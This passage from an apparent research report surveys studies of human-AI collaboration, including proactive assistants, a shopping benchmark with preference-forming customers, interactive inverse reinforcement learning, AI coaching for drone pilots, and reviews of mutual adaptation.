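In the trap, the assistant can respond only to requests, so the person has to make the first move. An assistant that could offer an example of the new kind of work would remove most of the risk, because the person could compare it with what they usually get and ignore it if it was worse.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) gives some reason to think people needn't find such offers intrusive. It tested an assistant that commented on what people had been browsing and offered to change the mix of items. Users rated the assistant's initiative 5.6 out of 7 for acceptability, and they felt as much in control as people who had to start the conversation themselves. But the assistant waited until they had scrolled past about 20 items, and it changed nothing until they agreed.

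People sometimes need an explanation as well as examples, because they may not understand why one example is better. Saracay and colleagues built a shopping test in which simulated customers could form some preferences only after seeing examples and others only after an explanation. They tested five leading models in the first half of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences from the start. When it had five turns of conversation with a customer who was still forming preferences, the two together picked the right item 28% of the time. None of the five models got above 56% in any product category in these conversations. Some, such as GPT-5.2, asked many questions that the customers couldn't yet answer.

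An assistant could also lead by committing to a policy first and watching how its partner responds, as in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021). The AI does not initially know the reward it shares with the partner. It can learn this reward efficiently if its policy strongly affects the situations the partner faces, because the partner's choices in varied situations reveal more about what they want. The partner can make mistakes, but the model assumes that they try to respond well to whatever the AI does.

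Too much help can stop people from learning. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an AI coach for people learning to race drones. The coach shares the controls, then steps back so that learners can make their own mistakes. In a study with 33 people, it led to significantly more learning than other AI coaches did. This is one of the few studies in this report that measured whether real people improved, although they were learning to fly a drone rather than to work with the coach.

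Few studies have looked at people and AI assistants learning from each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI working together. Both sides adapted in 7 of them, only the people in 12, only the AI in 8, and neither in 23. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that simulations can't fill this gap, because a simulated partner learns in whatever way its designers assumed.
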